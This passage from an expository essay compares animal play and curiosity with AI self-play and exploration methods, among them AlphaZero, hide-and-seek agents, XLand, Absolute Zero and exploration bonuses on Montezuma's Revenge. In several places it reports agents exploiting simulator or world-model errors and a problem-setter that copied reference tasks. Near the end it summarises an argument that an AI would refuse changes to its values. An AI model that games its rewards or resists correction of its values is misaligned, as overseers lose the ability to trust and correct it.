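4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to π and *v* closer to *z*. The updated network plays the next games.

The adjustment reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

If the network estimated 0.2 for a position and then won, the first term is 0.64. With an estimate of 0.9, it would be 0.01. The second term shrinks as the network's probabilities approach those of the search. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large.

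The loop works because searching usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to favor those moves before any search, so the next search starts from better guesses. Search still made a big difference at the end of training, when the program was rated 5,185 with it and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75 percent chance of winning.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network played 29 million games in 40 days. It beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals online, by 89 games to 11. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted the experts' moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day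 of training.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Each match against a leading program lasted 100 games.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
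| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times were short, but 5,000 specialized chips working in parallel generated an enormous amount of practice. A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a system could be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

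In Mallpress and Špinka's model, young animals play because the real activity could kill them. AlphaZero could practice on real chess instead of a safer imitation, because a lost game used up only computing time.

### Why an equal opponent produces a curriculum

A curriculum is a series of tasks that become harder as the learner improves. Normally a teacher has to choose them. In self-play, the opponent improves whenever the learner does, so the difficulty rises without anyone adjusting it.

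An even match is also the most informative kind. If a player wins with probability *p*, the uncertainty about the result, measured in bits, is:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The result of a game provides 1 bit of information when each player has a 50 percent chance of winning, but only 0.08 bits when one player has a 99 percent chance. A beginner who loses every game to a champion can learn almost nothing from the results about which moves were better. Under the self-assessment hypothesis, closely matched playmates are useful to animals for a similar reason, but an animal has to find such a partner, while a program can play against a copy of itself.

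*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of opponent by training a language model on simple games. Against a fixed opponent, a version of Google's Gemini, the model won none of its games early in training and 62.5 percent late in training. Against a slightly earlier version of itself, it won between 50 and 53 percent throughout. The model trained against itself also improved more on reasoning tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model trained against the fixed opponent had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

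An even score doesn't prove that either player is learning, because two players who have stopped improving will also split their games. Copies playing each other can also settle into a narrow style or cycle through strategies, with each new one beating the last but losing to an older one. Developers reduce this risk by using a wider mix of opponents.

### Hide-and-seek and XLand

Self-play can produce skills that were never directly rewarded. In the OpenAI project *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated area with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were hidden and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40 percent of each game, when neither team could score. Neither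 team earned anything for using the objects.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the area. The researchers thought no new strategies would follow. But by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

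Each strategy created a new problem for the other team. The researchers also trained agents with an exploration bonus instead of a game. Those agents moved boxes a lot when the bonus depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it depended on everything they could observe. Competition directed the agents toward useful objects without a researcher pointing them out.

The skills were less general than they looked. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tests of memory and building, and training on hide-and-seek had helped on only three, by small margins. The researchers also doubted that more training in the same environment would produce a seventh strategy. Fewer strategies appeared when they varied the layout less.

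*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's XLand, which varied the game itself. Software generated three-dimensional worlds and combined simple relations into goals, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. Other players might help, compete or do some of each. The training system kept changing the tasks to suit the agents' current abilities, which worked much better than choosing tasks at random from a fixed range.

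One agent had trained on 700,000 different games in XLand, but never on Capture the Flag. The first time it played that game, it carried its opponent's cube back to its own base and scored. The trained agents earned some reward in every test task that humans could solve, though this doesn't mean they played well. XLand gave the agents the kind of variety an animal might get from playing in different places with different partners, but they were still rewarded only for reaching the goals they were given.

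### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can play both sides of a game, or invent problems and then solve them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the second approach. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever part is missing. Ordinary software runs the program and checks the answer.

The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If it solves a problem in a share *s* of its attempts, the reward is 1 − *s*, except that the reward is zero if it always or never solves the problem. A problem it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves half the time earns 0.5. The reward for a problem falls as the model masters it, so the formula acts as a curriculum. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a simpler rule, which discards problems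 that the model solves in none or all of eight attempts.

With this training, the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best similar model trained on problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more. "Zero" describes only the self-play stage, since the model had already learned from a lot of human text and code.

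Playing games can also improve a model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Its average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7. A model already trained extensively in reasoning improved only from 60.4 to 61.8. The method also depended on correcting for the built-in advantage that one side in a game may have. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

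Self-play often stalls when the model sets its own problems, because a problem can be hard without being useful for learning. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. When rewarded only for difficulty, the problem-setter drifted toward long, convoluted statements that were hard but taught little, and more than 80 percent of its problems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". The researchers added a third role, the Guide, which scored each problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the model had not yet proved.

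A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the Guide kept improving for 200 rounds and eventually solved more of about 3,300 target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem by then, so this is better evidence of sustained learning than of greater skill. The estimated long-run success rate was 7 percent higher with the Guide than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems.

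Other researchers have reported related failures. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes curricula that look more varied than they are because the problems differ in wording but exercise the same skill. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the problem-setter when a problem would push the solver in the same direction as a set of reference tasks. In one experiment, the problem-setter learned to copy the reference tasks it had seen, so the researchers had to add a reward for novelty.

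In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained one network to write small programs that produce strings of bytes, and another to predict the strings. Both started from random parameters, as AlphaZero had. The researchers rewarded the first network for programs that extended what the second had recently been learning. Difficulty alone was a bad reward here too, because random bytes are impossible to predict and teach nothing. With more computation, the second network became steadily better at predicting text, images and music, though it had never trained on any. It could learn general patterns such as repetition this way, but not facts such as the capital of France.

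*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues mathematically that a closed loop can't add information by itself. In chess, the rules correct the players from outside the loop, and in *Absolute Zero* the software that runs the programs does the same. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that questions in ordinary language have no comparable check.

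That helps explain why Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found most of the research concentrated on tasks with answers that software can verify. In one of their experiments, a model learned partly from its own unverified answers. Its mathematics score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, then leveled off or fell. They also tested AI judges on pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead the judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54 percent of the time, and 75 percent when given explicit criteria. Self-play is therefore a much better substitute for practice at chess or proofs than at conversation.

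### Simulated bodies and learned worlds

Young mammals that wrestle and tumble learn to control their bodies at some risk of injury. A robot can practice in a simulator, where falls do not damage it. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that MuJoCo Playground, a free set of tools from Google DeepMind, had made it relatively easy to teach robots to see and move in simulation and then transfer those skills to real machines.

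A simulator never matches reality exactly, so engineers vary it. The floor may be slippery in one run, and a leg may be heavier or a motor weaker in the next. A robot that trains this way can't memorize one set of conditions. It has to use its first few movements to find out what body and floor it has, and the real world then becomes one more variation. This resembles Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff's idea that animals play to train for the unexpected, except that the software creates the loss of control, so the robot doesn't have to seek it out.

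When engineers can't write an accurate simulator, they can train a neural network, called a world model, to predict what will happen after each action. An agent can then practice inside these predictions. Google researchers trained a network on recordings of an agent playing a video game, and the network could then generate the game frame by frame in response to a player's actions.

Errors build up in a world model because each prediction starts from the one before. If every step had an independent 99 percent chance of being right, a sequence of 100 steps would be entirely right only 37 percent of the time. An agent may also learn to exploit the errors. AlphaZero avoided both problems because its search used the exact rules of the game.

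### Kittens and robot cats

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that play solves a problem most machines don't have. A kitten pounces on imaginary prey because it has to learn to hunt before its life depends on it. Its mother can already hunt, but nobody can copy her brain into the kitten's head, and her genes can't carry everything she has learned. Every generation of cats therefore has to learn such skills again.

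A robot cat could receive a complete set of trained parameters on the day it was built. It would still have to adjust to small differences in its own legs and sensors, but training in varied simulations could prepare it to do this in seconds or minutes. If that failed, the robots could pool their raw experience and learn from each other's attempts. Branwen concludes that such machines may never learn or evolve to play, because play is a response to the limits of biological bodies and brains.

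The argument is strong where many copies do the same job. Each kitten has to learn for itself, but a trained program can be copied. If a million computers ran copies of the chess version of AlphaZero, its 44 million training games would come to 44 per copy. AlphaZero still had to play all those games before it could be copied. Copying spares later agents from relearning, but the first one still has to learn, in a simulator or from recordings of humans and other agents. An agent built for a single unusual job would have no trained predecessor to copy.

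An agent that practices in simulation also learns the simulator's mistakes. Box surfing worked only because the simulation let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were gripping. A real robot that tried this wouldn't move. Random variation helps with conditions that engineers thought to vary, such as friction, but it can't include hazards they left out.

Adjusting to a new task may also take more than a few seconds. In XLand, Stooke and colleagues greatly improved their agent's performance on new tasks with 100 million further steps of practice. That is about five months of continuous play at normal speed, but it took around 30 minutes of computing, so the agent still needed practice but not a long childhood. Pooling experience would spread the benefit to other robots if their owners agreed to share data. Competing companies might not agree, and customers might object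 to sharing recordings from their homes.

Branwen's example is cats, but the experiments Sharpe describes found no effect of play on how well cats caught mice. Kittens may be learning something else, or tuning their response to stress. This weakens the example more than the conclusion, because a robot doesn't have to tune stress hormones or grow a brain and would therefore have little use for those benefits either.

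### How self-play differs from play

Self-play fits poorly with Burghardt's requirement that play be voluntary or rewarding in itself. Animals choose to play; one invites another, and either can walk away. DeepMind's training software started all of AlphaZero's games, and the reward came from the result, as it would in a serious contest. The model in *Absolute Zero* chooses which problem to set but not whether to set one.

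AlphaZero stopped training after 700,000 updates to its network in each game because the researchers had set that limit. Nothing in the program corresponded to being tired, bored or afraid, whereas a meerkat stops playing when it is hungry or an eagle appears.

Animals have to arrange role reversal between themselves, but in self-play it happens automatically. AlphaZero's network played both White and Black, and in hide-and-seek a single network controlled both the hiders and the seekers. A stronger animal may hold back to keep a weaker partner playing. AlphaZero's opponent was a copy that was equally strong and couldn't leave, so letting it win would have served no purpose.

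AlphaZero's training most closely resembles animal play in how it differed from the real thing. In training, AlphaZero spent about 40 milliseconds on each chess move, and the software added random variation to its choices, which led it into positions it would otherwise have avoided. In matches, it had a minute per move and always chose the move its search ranked highest. Young animals at play also perform serious actions more loosely and with more variation. But AlphaZero's practice ended when its training did, whereas adults of many species still play.

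Self-play keeps practice, one likely function of animal play, but drops most of the behavior that makes play recognizable. Hanson expected emulated minds to keep playing, partly for practice and partly to build trust. Agents with a good simulator can practice in other ways, but a program that competes only against copies of itself does not learn whether a stranger will keep a promise.

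## Montezuma's Revenge and artificial curiosity

AlphaZero got feedback from the result of every game it played, but in some tasks an agent gets no reward until it has done nearly everything right. The best-known example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which the player searches rooms for keys and treasure while avoiding traps. Most early agents scored close to zero. For several years researchers used the game to test exploration bonuses, the nearest thing in AI to built-in curiosity.

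### Why random play fails

The first reward in the game is a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) divides the route to it into five stages: climbing down a ladder, getting down a rope, climbing down a second ladder, jumping over a skull and climbing up a third ladder. The chance of completing the route by luck is the product of the chances of completing each stage. If a player had a one in ten chance at each stage, it would complete the whole route one time in 100,000. In the real game, an agent that presses buttons at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

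To illustrate the problem, Salimans and Chen describe an agent walking blindly along a cliff. At each of *N* positions, one action moves the agent forward and the other makes it fall off and start again. The only reward is at the far end. A random agent needs on the order of 2^*N* steps to reach it, or about a million when *N* is 20.

They avoided this problem by using a recording of a person playing Montezuma's Revenge. The agent began one jump from the key, and the software gradually moved the starting point back toward the beginning. This makes the training time grow roughly with *N*² instead of 2^*N*. Their agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the person in the recording. But when the software randomly repeated some of the agent's actions, the average score fell to 10,000. The method also works only if somebody has already found the way.

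### Counting visits

An exploration bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it finds a key. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe the usual method as a weighted sum, which in its simplest form is:

total reward = task reward + *β* × bonus

The oldest kind of bonus depends on how often the agent has been in its current state, and it shrinks with each visit. This works badly in a video game because exactly the same screen rarely appears twice, so almost every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that treats similar screens as partly the same. Their agent has a model of how likely each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability *ρ* before seeing it and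 *ρ*′ just afterward, the estimated count is:

*N* = *ρ*(1 − *ρ*′) / (*ρ*′ − *ρ*)

If seeing a screen once raises the probability the model assigns to it from 1 to 2 percent, the model was trained on few similar screens, and the formula gives a count of about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.1 percent, the count is about 10. The bonus was 0.05/√(*N* + 0.01), which is 0.5 for an entirely new screen, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred.

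Earlier agents could not reliably leave the first room. With this bonus, the agent regularly moved through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and its best run scored 6,600.

### Surprise and the noisy television

Another kind of bonus rewards surprise. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and the bonus is the size of the model's error. As a room becomes predictable, the bonus shrinks toward zero, and the agent has a reason to move on. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

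The weakness of this bonus is that some things never become predictable. An agent watching static on a television can't guess the next picture however long it watches, so the bonus never runs out. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports an experiment in which agents in a virtual maze could change the channel on a television. They learned to reach the goal far more slowly with the television there, though some eventually did.

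In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck on randomness, much as it can in front of a television showing random images. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a prediction-error bonus in a version of the game that sometimes repeated the agent's last action. Near a doorway, the agent couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, so it ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while a standard agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

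### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues kept the prediction error but changed what the agent had to predict. A neural network with random parameters that never change, the target, turns each screen *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*). The numbers have no meaning. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same list from the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the squared distance between the two lists:

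bonus(*x*) = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

If the target outputs 0.3 and −0.8 and the predictor outputs 0.1 and −0.5, the bonus is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. The bonus shrinks as the predictor trains on similar screens. The target's output depends only on the current screen, so chance can't make it unpredictable. At the doorway, both possible outcomes are familiar screens, so the bonus is small either way.

The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player, and often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Even an agent rewarded only with the bonus, and not for points, found more than half of the rooms.

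Once the agent had earned all the points it knew how to earn reliably, it often began to do dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations kept earning the agent an exploration bonus because they are hard to reach and so remained rare in its experience. The behavior looks a lot like play, since it earned no points and began when the agent had run out of reliable ways to earn them. But the bonus rewarded it, and Burda and colleagues report no later benefit.

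The bonus did not help the agent plan for the long term. The first level has six doors and only four single-use keys, and the player must open the last two doors to finish it. This requires leaving two easier doors shut and giving up the immediate reward for opening them, which the agent rarely did.

Random network distillation also does not fully solve the television problem. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a maze in which the agent carried a television and could watch it at any time. Watching it still earned the largest bonus, probably because the pictures kept changing. An agent with no bonus did at least as well in the maze as one that received it.

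### Go-Explore and Agent57

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blamed much of the difficulty on poor memory. An agent may forget how to reach a promising place, or its own exploring may lead it astray on the way back. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and repeats four steps:

1. The software picks a saved place, favoring promising ones.
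2. It restores the game to that point.
3. The agent takes random actions from there.
4. The software saves any new kind of place, along with the route to it.

The researchers then trained a neural network on the best routes so that it could play when the game was less predictable. The network averaged 43,791 points. When the archive also recorded the level, room, position and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

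Go-Explore also solved a task in which a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a bonus based on visit counts, using the same description of the scene, never earned a reward in 50 times as many frames. This is strong evidence that record-keeping can replace an agent's curiosity, at least in a simulator, because the software selects where to explore and the agent only acts at random. The result fits the earlier finding that a worm-hunting agent with a good memory needed no reward for exploring. But restoring a saved point works only in a simulation, so in the real world an agent would have to find its own way back. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to do this.

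DeepMind's Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) kept the bonus but adjusted its weight according to results. It trained 32 policies together, ranging from very exploratory to purely score-maximizing. A controller chose one before each game and learned which choices worked from the game score alone. The controller could choose a more exploratory policy early in training and drop it later.

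Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark. It scored 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge, while MuZero, a strong DeepMind system that plans ahead, scored zero. A related agent with a similar controller but no novelty bonus scored only 3,000 on that game, but it did better than Agent57 on 44 of the 57 games, though sometimes by very little. Agent57 did better on 11, including several where rewards are especially hard to find. Built-in curiosity therefore seems to help when rewards are rare and hurt slightly when they aren't, although the two agents also differed in other ways.

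| Player | Score on Montezuma's Revenge | Special help |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | None |
| Visit counts, 2016 | 3,700 | None |
| Prediction error, 2018 | 400 | None |
| Random network distillation, 2018 | 8,152 | None |
| One demonstration, 2018 | 74,500 | A recording and chosen starting points |
| Go-Explore, 2020 | 43,791 | Saved starting points |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, 2020 | 1,731,645 | Saved starting points and information about the game |
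| Agent57, 2020 | 9,352 | None |

Researchers added different amounts of randomness to the game, so small differences between these scores mean little.

### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

Schmidhuber had suggested a repair for the television problem in 1991, which was to reward errors that shrink. If *e*ₙ is the agent's error before it learns from an observation and *e*ₙ₊₁ is the error afterward, the reward is the learning progress:

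*e*ₙ − *e*ₙ₊₁

Suppose an agent's error falls from 10 to 8 in a new room and stays at 50 in front of the television. A bonus for surprise is larger at the television, but a bonus for progress is 2 in the room and zero at the television. The progress bonus is also zero in a room the agent already understands.

Progress is harder to measure than surprise because the agent has to compare its present model with an earlier one. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trained a second network to estimate how large the earlier model's error would have been. They tested the method on a simple driving task, with and without an action that replaced the agent's view with random numbers. Without that action, their agent reached 77 percent of the possible situations, while several rivals reached about 90 percent. When the action was available, their agent reached 67 percent, more than any rival,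 and one rival fell from 91 to 13 percent. Protecting an agent from noise may therefore reduce its exploration when there is no noise.

On Montezuma's Revenge, their agent began to score well within 20 million steps, compared with about 50 million for random network distillation. Hou and colleagues still call the noisy television an open problem. Researchers also disagree about the formula for learning progress. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that the reward should ignore whether the change in error is positive or negative, so a sudden rise in error would also attract the agent.

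*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes changing the environment instead of the reward. If agents had a limited supply of energy, they couldn't repeat one rewarding routine forever, such as watching the television, because they would eventually have to leave to find food.

### What makes people curious

Psychologists had to explain why animals work at puzzles that bring no food. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, credits Daniel Berlyne with showing how properties such as complexity or surprise can trigger exploration. George Loewenstein's later "information gap" account, which *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* summarizes, puts more emphasis on what a person already knows. In this account, people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. According to *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with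 Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, a little knowledge can strengthen curiosity by raising new questions, and more knowledge then satisfies it. Curiosity is therefore strongest when uncertainty is moderate.

Baldassarre also says that curiosity serves to give an animal knowledge and skills it may use much later, whereas hunger leads it to something it can use at once. Hunger returns every day, but curiosity about a particular thing usually ends for good once the animal has learned it.

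More recent work has tested whether people follow learning progress, as Schmidhuber's repaired agent does. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 four-year-olds in the Netherlands play a touchscreen game in which they guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. Each character followed a partly random pattern, and a child could switch characters at any time. The researchers fitted statistical models to the choices and found that children preferred characters that were newer to them and that offered more learning progress.

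Children who were more drawn to progress also learned better. Following progress may have helped them, or good learners may have had more progress to follow. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, adults also stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it.

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) describes such measures as rules of thumb that take little computation and keep people from wasting effort on things they can't learn. If this is right, human curiosity is partly a shortcut for a mind that can't work out in advance how useful each piece of knowledge will be. People also find curiosity pleasurable, since the prospect of an answer activates some of the same brain circuits as food does. Neither the game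 nor the statistical models show that this pleasure is necessary.

### Why language models stop varying their answers

Language models that learn to reason can get stuck in a similar way. A problem the model never solves gives it no useful signal, just as the game gives none to an agent that never reaches the key. On problems it can solve, its answers tend to become more alike, and it may lose methods that would have worked on harder problems.

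A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a model uses method A 60 percent of the time and method B 10 percent of the time, and both are always right. The rest of the time it uses method C, which is always wrong. A correct answer earns 1, so the average reward is 0.7. The model turns a score for each method into a probability, and in the basic form of this training each score changes in proportion to:

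probability of the method × (its reward − average reward)

| Method | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 60% | +0.18 | 67.5% |
| B (right) | 10% | +0.03 | 9.7% |
| C (wrong) | 30% | −0.21 | 22.8% |

Method B has become slightly rarer even though it never failed. The model used method A more often, so training reinforced method A more.

A bonus for unusual correct answers would counteract this. For method B's score to rise as fast as method A's, the bonus would have to be 1, as much as the reward for being right. A bonus that large would greatly distort the rewards, because even if method B worked only half the time, it would earn as much reward on average as method A, which always works. A developer would therefore have reason to fade the bonus out after the model had tried the alternatives, or to adjust its size according to results,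 as Agent57's controller does.

A bonus for any unusual answer, right or wrong, would recreate the noisy-television problem, because a model can always write new gibberish. Even a correct answer may be an old method in new wording. *R-Diverse* describes a similar false variety in problems that models set for themselves.

### Exploring after the bonus ends

Whether an agent keeps exploring without a bonus depends on how the bonus ends. In random network distillation, the bonus fades by itself in familiar surroundings and returns in new ones. Hou and colleagues saw the same pattern in Montezuma's Revenge, where their agent's bonus gradually declined, then jumped when the agent entered an unseen region. Such an agent keeps its drive to explore even when nothing around it is new enough to trigger it.

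Developers can also remove the bonus. Further training on the task reward alone will tend to eliminate exploration that wastes time. If training ends when the bonus is removed, the model keeps the habit, so a language model that learned to try unusual methods for a bonus could keep trying them when it works for customers.

The Atari scores don't show how long such habits last, because most of the agents still had their bonus. A better test would train some agents with a bonus and others without one until they scored equally well, then remove the bonus and move them all to unfamiliar worlds. If the agents trained with the bonus explored more, and still did so after a lot of further training without it, their curiosity would have outlasted the reward that produced it.

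### Calculating what information is worth

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a sufficiently capable AI might not need a drive to explore. The essay appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, in the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It accepts that any effective mind has to investigate things it doesn't understand. Human curiosity also includes pleasure in finding out and a belief that knowledge is good in itself, but the essay argues that an AI could investigate without either.

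It could calculate the value of information instead. If *a* is an action, *s* is what the agent might find out and *U* is how well things turn out, then:

value of information = E[max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*)

The first term is the average result if the agent learns *s* before choosing, and the second is the best average result if it chooses now. Suppose an agent can take a safe route worth 10 or enter an unknown room. The room has a 20 percent chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its average value is 6. Without more information, the agent should take the safe route. If it could look through a window first, it would enter only when the room was valuable, and its average result would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14. The look is therefore worth 14 − 10 = 4, and the agent should take it if doing so reduces its reward by less than 4. A look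 at a noisy television wouldn't change the agent's choice, so it is worth nothing.

One objection is that some discoveries can't be anticipated. A curious person might dig at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and find treasure. The essay replies that people already have instincts about which oddities deserve attention, and that these instincts evolved because they worked. An AI could study past discoveries, notice what kinds of information later proved useful, and set aside some effort for similar cases. It wouldn't waste time on puzzle games, and it could revise its rules for what to explore much faster than evolution can.

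The essay also doubts that an AI without curiosity would choose to acquire it for the pleasure. People open car doors to get into the car, and few would want a drug that made opening the doors delightful. The essay also imagines an AI that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then stop exploring and eat the best one forever, without minding the repetition. This is close to the future without fun that Bostrom feared.

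### A fleet of closed-minded robots

Branwen reaches a similar conclusion in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* by considering many agents at once. He thinks curiosity is useful only if the world contains things that are new but learnable, and if the agent has a memory, a way to use what it learns and a life long enough to benefit from it. An animal has to meet these conditions on its own, but a robot in a fleet that shares what it learns does not.

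Suppose a company's central model gives one theory of how a machine works a 70 percent chance of being right, a second theory 20 percent and a third 10 percent. The company could send out 1,000 robots and have 700 act as if the first theory were certain, 200 do the same for the second and 100 for the third. Each robot would stick to its theory until it succeeded or failed. The central model would learn from all the results, and the company would then send out robots in new proportions. Researchers call this method posterior sampling, and it lets the fleet explore very well even though each robot acts on only one theory.

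Branwen adds that a large enough fleet of robots may need little deliberate exploration. Some robots will come across rare events by accident, and a little random variation in their behavior may provide the rest of the exploration needed. Robots could also learn from the many existing videos of people trying foolish things.

The argument depends on whether selection acts on the whole fleet or on each robot. A robot that destroys itself testing a bad theory is useful to a company that owns the whole fleet. If each robot had to pay for its own upkeep and copies, those assigned unlikely theories would usually disappear, and their rivals would benefit from their discoveries. Independent agents would have more reason to judge for themselves when exploring was worth the risk.

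### Whether calculation can replace the drive

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that exact methods, which weigh every possibility by its probability, usually require too much computation when an agent can be in very many states.

Looking only one step ahead is easier but can mislead the agent. If a treasure chest needs two keys, learning where one is doesn't help unless the agent plans to look for the other too. Bellemare and colleagues also conclude, from an earlier proof, that a bonus proportional to what the agent learns immediately will make it explore too little to guarantee near-optimal behavior.

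A real agent therefore needs shortcuts, and the rules that the essay on If Anyone Builds It recommends for odd noises and patches of dirt are shortcuts too. An agent can follow them without feeling pleasure, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't show that an AI would need the human emotion. But it does make the contrast between calculation and curiosity less sharp, because an agent that can't predict how each discovery will be useful may do best with a general preference for what is new and learnable. That preference would look much like curiosity from the outside.

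The essay concedes in a footnote that an AI might come to value discovery for its own sake. It says that an AI rewarded early in training for random exploration could develop lasting instincts and desires about information, though these probably wouldn't closely resemble human curiosity. It adds that such an AI might well replace the drive with a more efficient calculation if it had the chance.

Another argument in the essay makes that replacement less certain. It describes an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes and refuses to become a happier kind of mind, because a happier mind would make fewer cubes. The AI judges the change by the values it already has. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have a reason to reject any change that removed that value. It might improve how it searched and still want to keep searching. Competition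 could still eliminate its curiosity if rivals found the same useful facts with fewer detours. Those detours are more likely to be useful in a world that keeps changing.

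## The social learning tournament and exploration in a changing world

The value of exploring depends on how long its results stay true. Suppose an agent has a known option that always gives a reward of 1 and an untried option whose reward is 2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. After each step, with probability *c*, the untried option's reward is redrawn from the same distribution, and the agent is told. This is a simple nonstationary environment, meaning that its rewards change while the agent is acting in it.

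A trial pays 0.4 on average, so it costs the agent 0.6 compared with the known option. One time in five the untried option turns out to be better, and the agent then earns an extra 1 on every later step until the next redraw. Averaged over good and bad luck, the gain is 0.2 for each later step. The average number of later steps is (1 − *c*)/*c*, so a trial pays only if:

0.2 × (1 − *c*)/*c* > 0.6

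This holds when *c* is below 0.25.

| Chance of a redraw, *c* | Later steps before a redraw | Average net gain from a trial | Best share of steps to spend on trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit | One trial, then none |
| 0.01 | 99 | 19.2 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 | Makes no difference |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | None |

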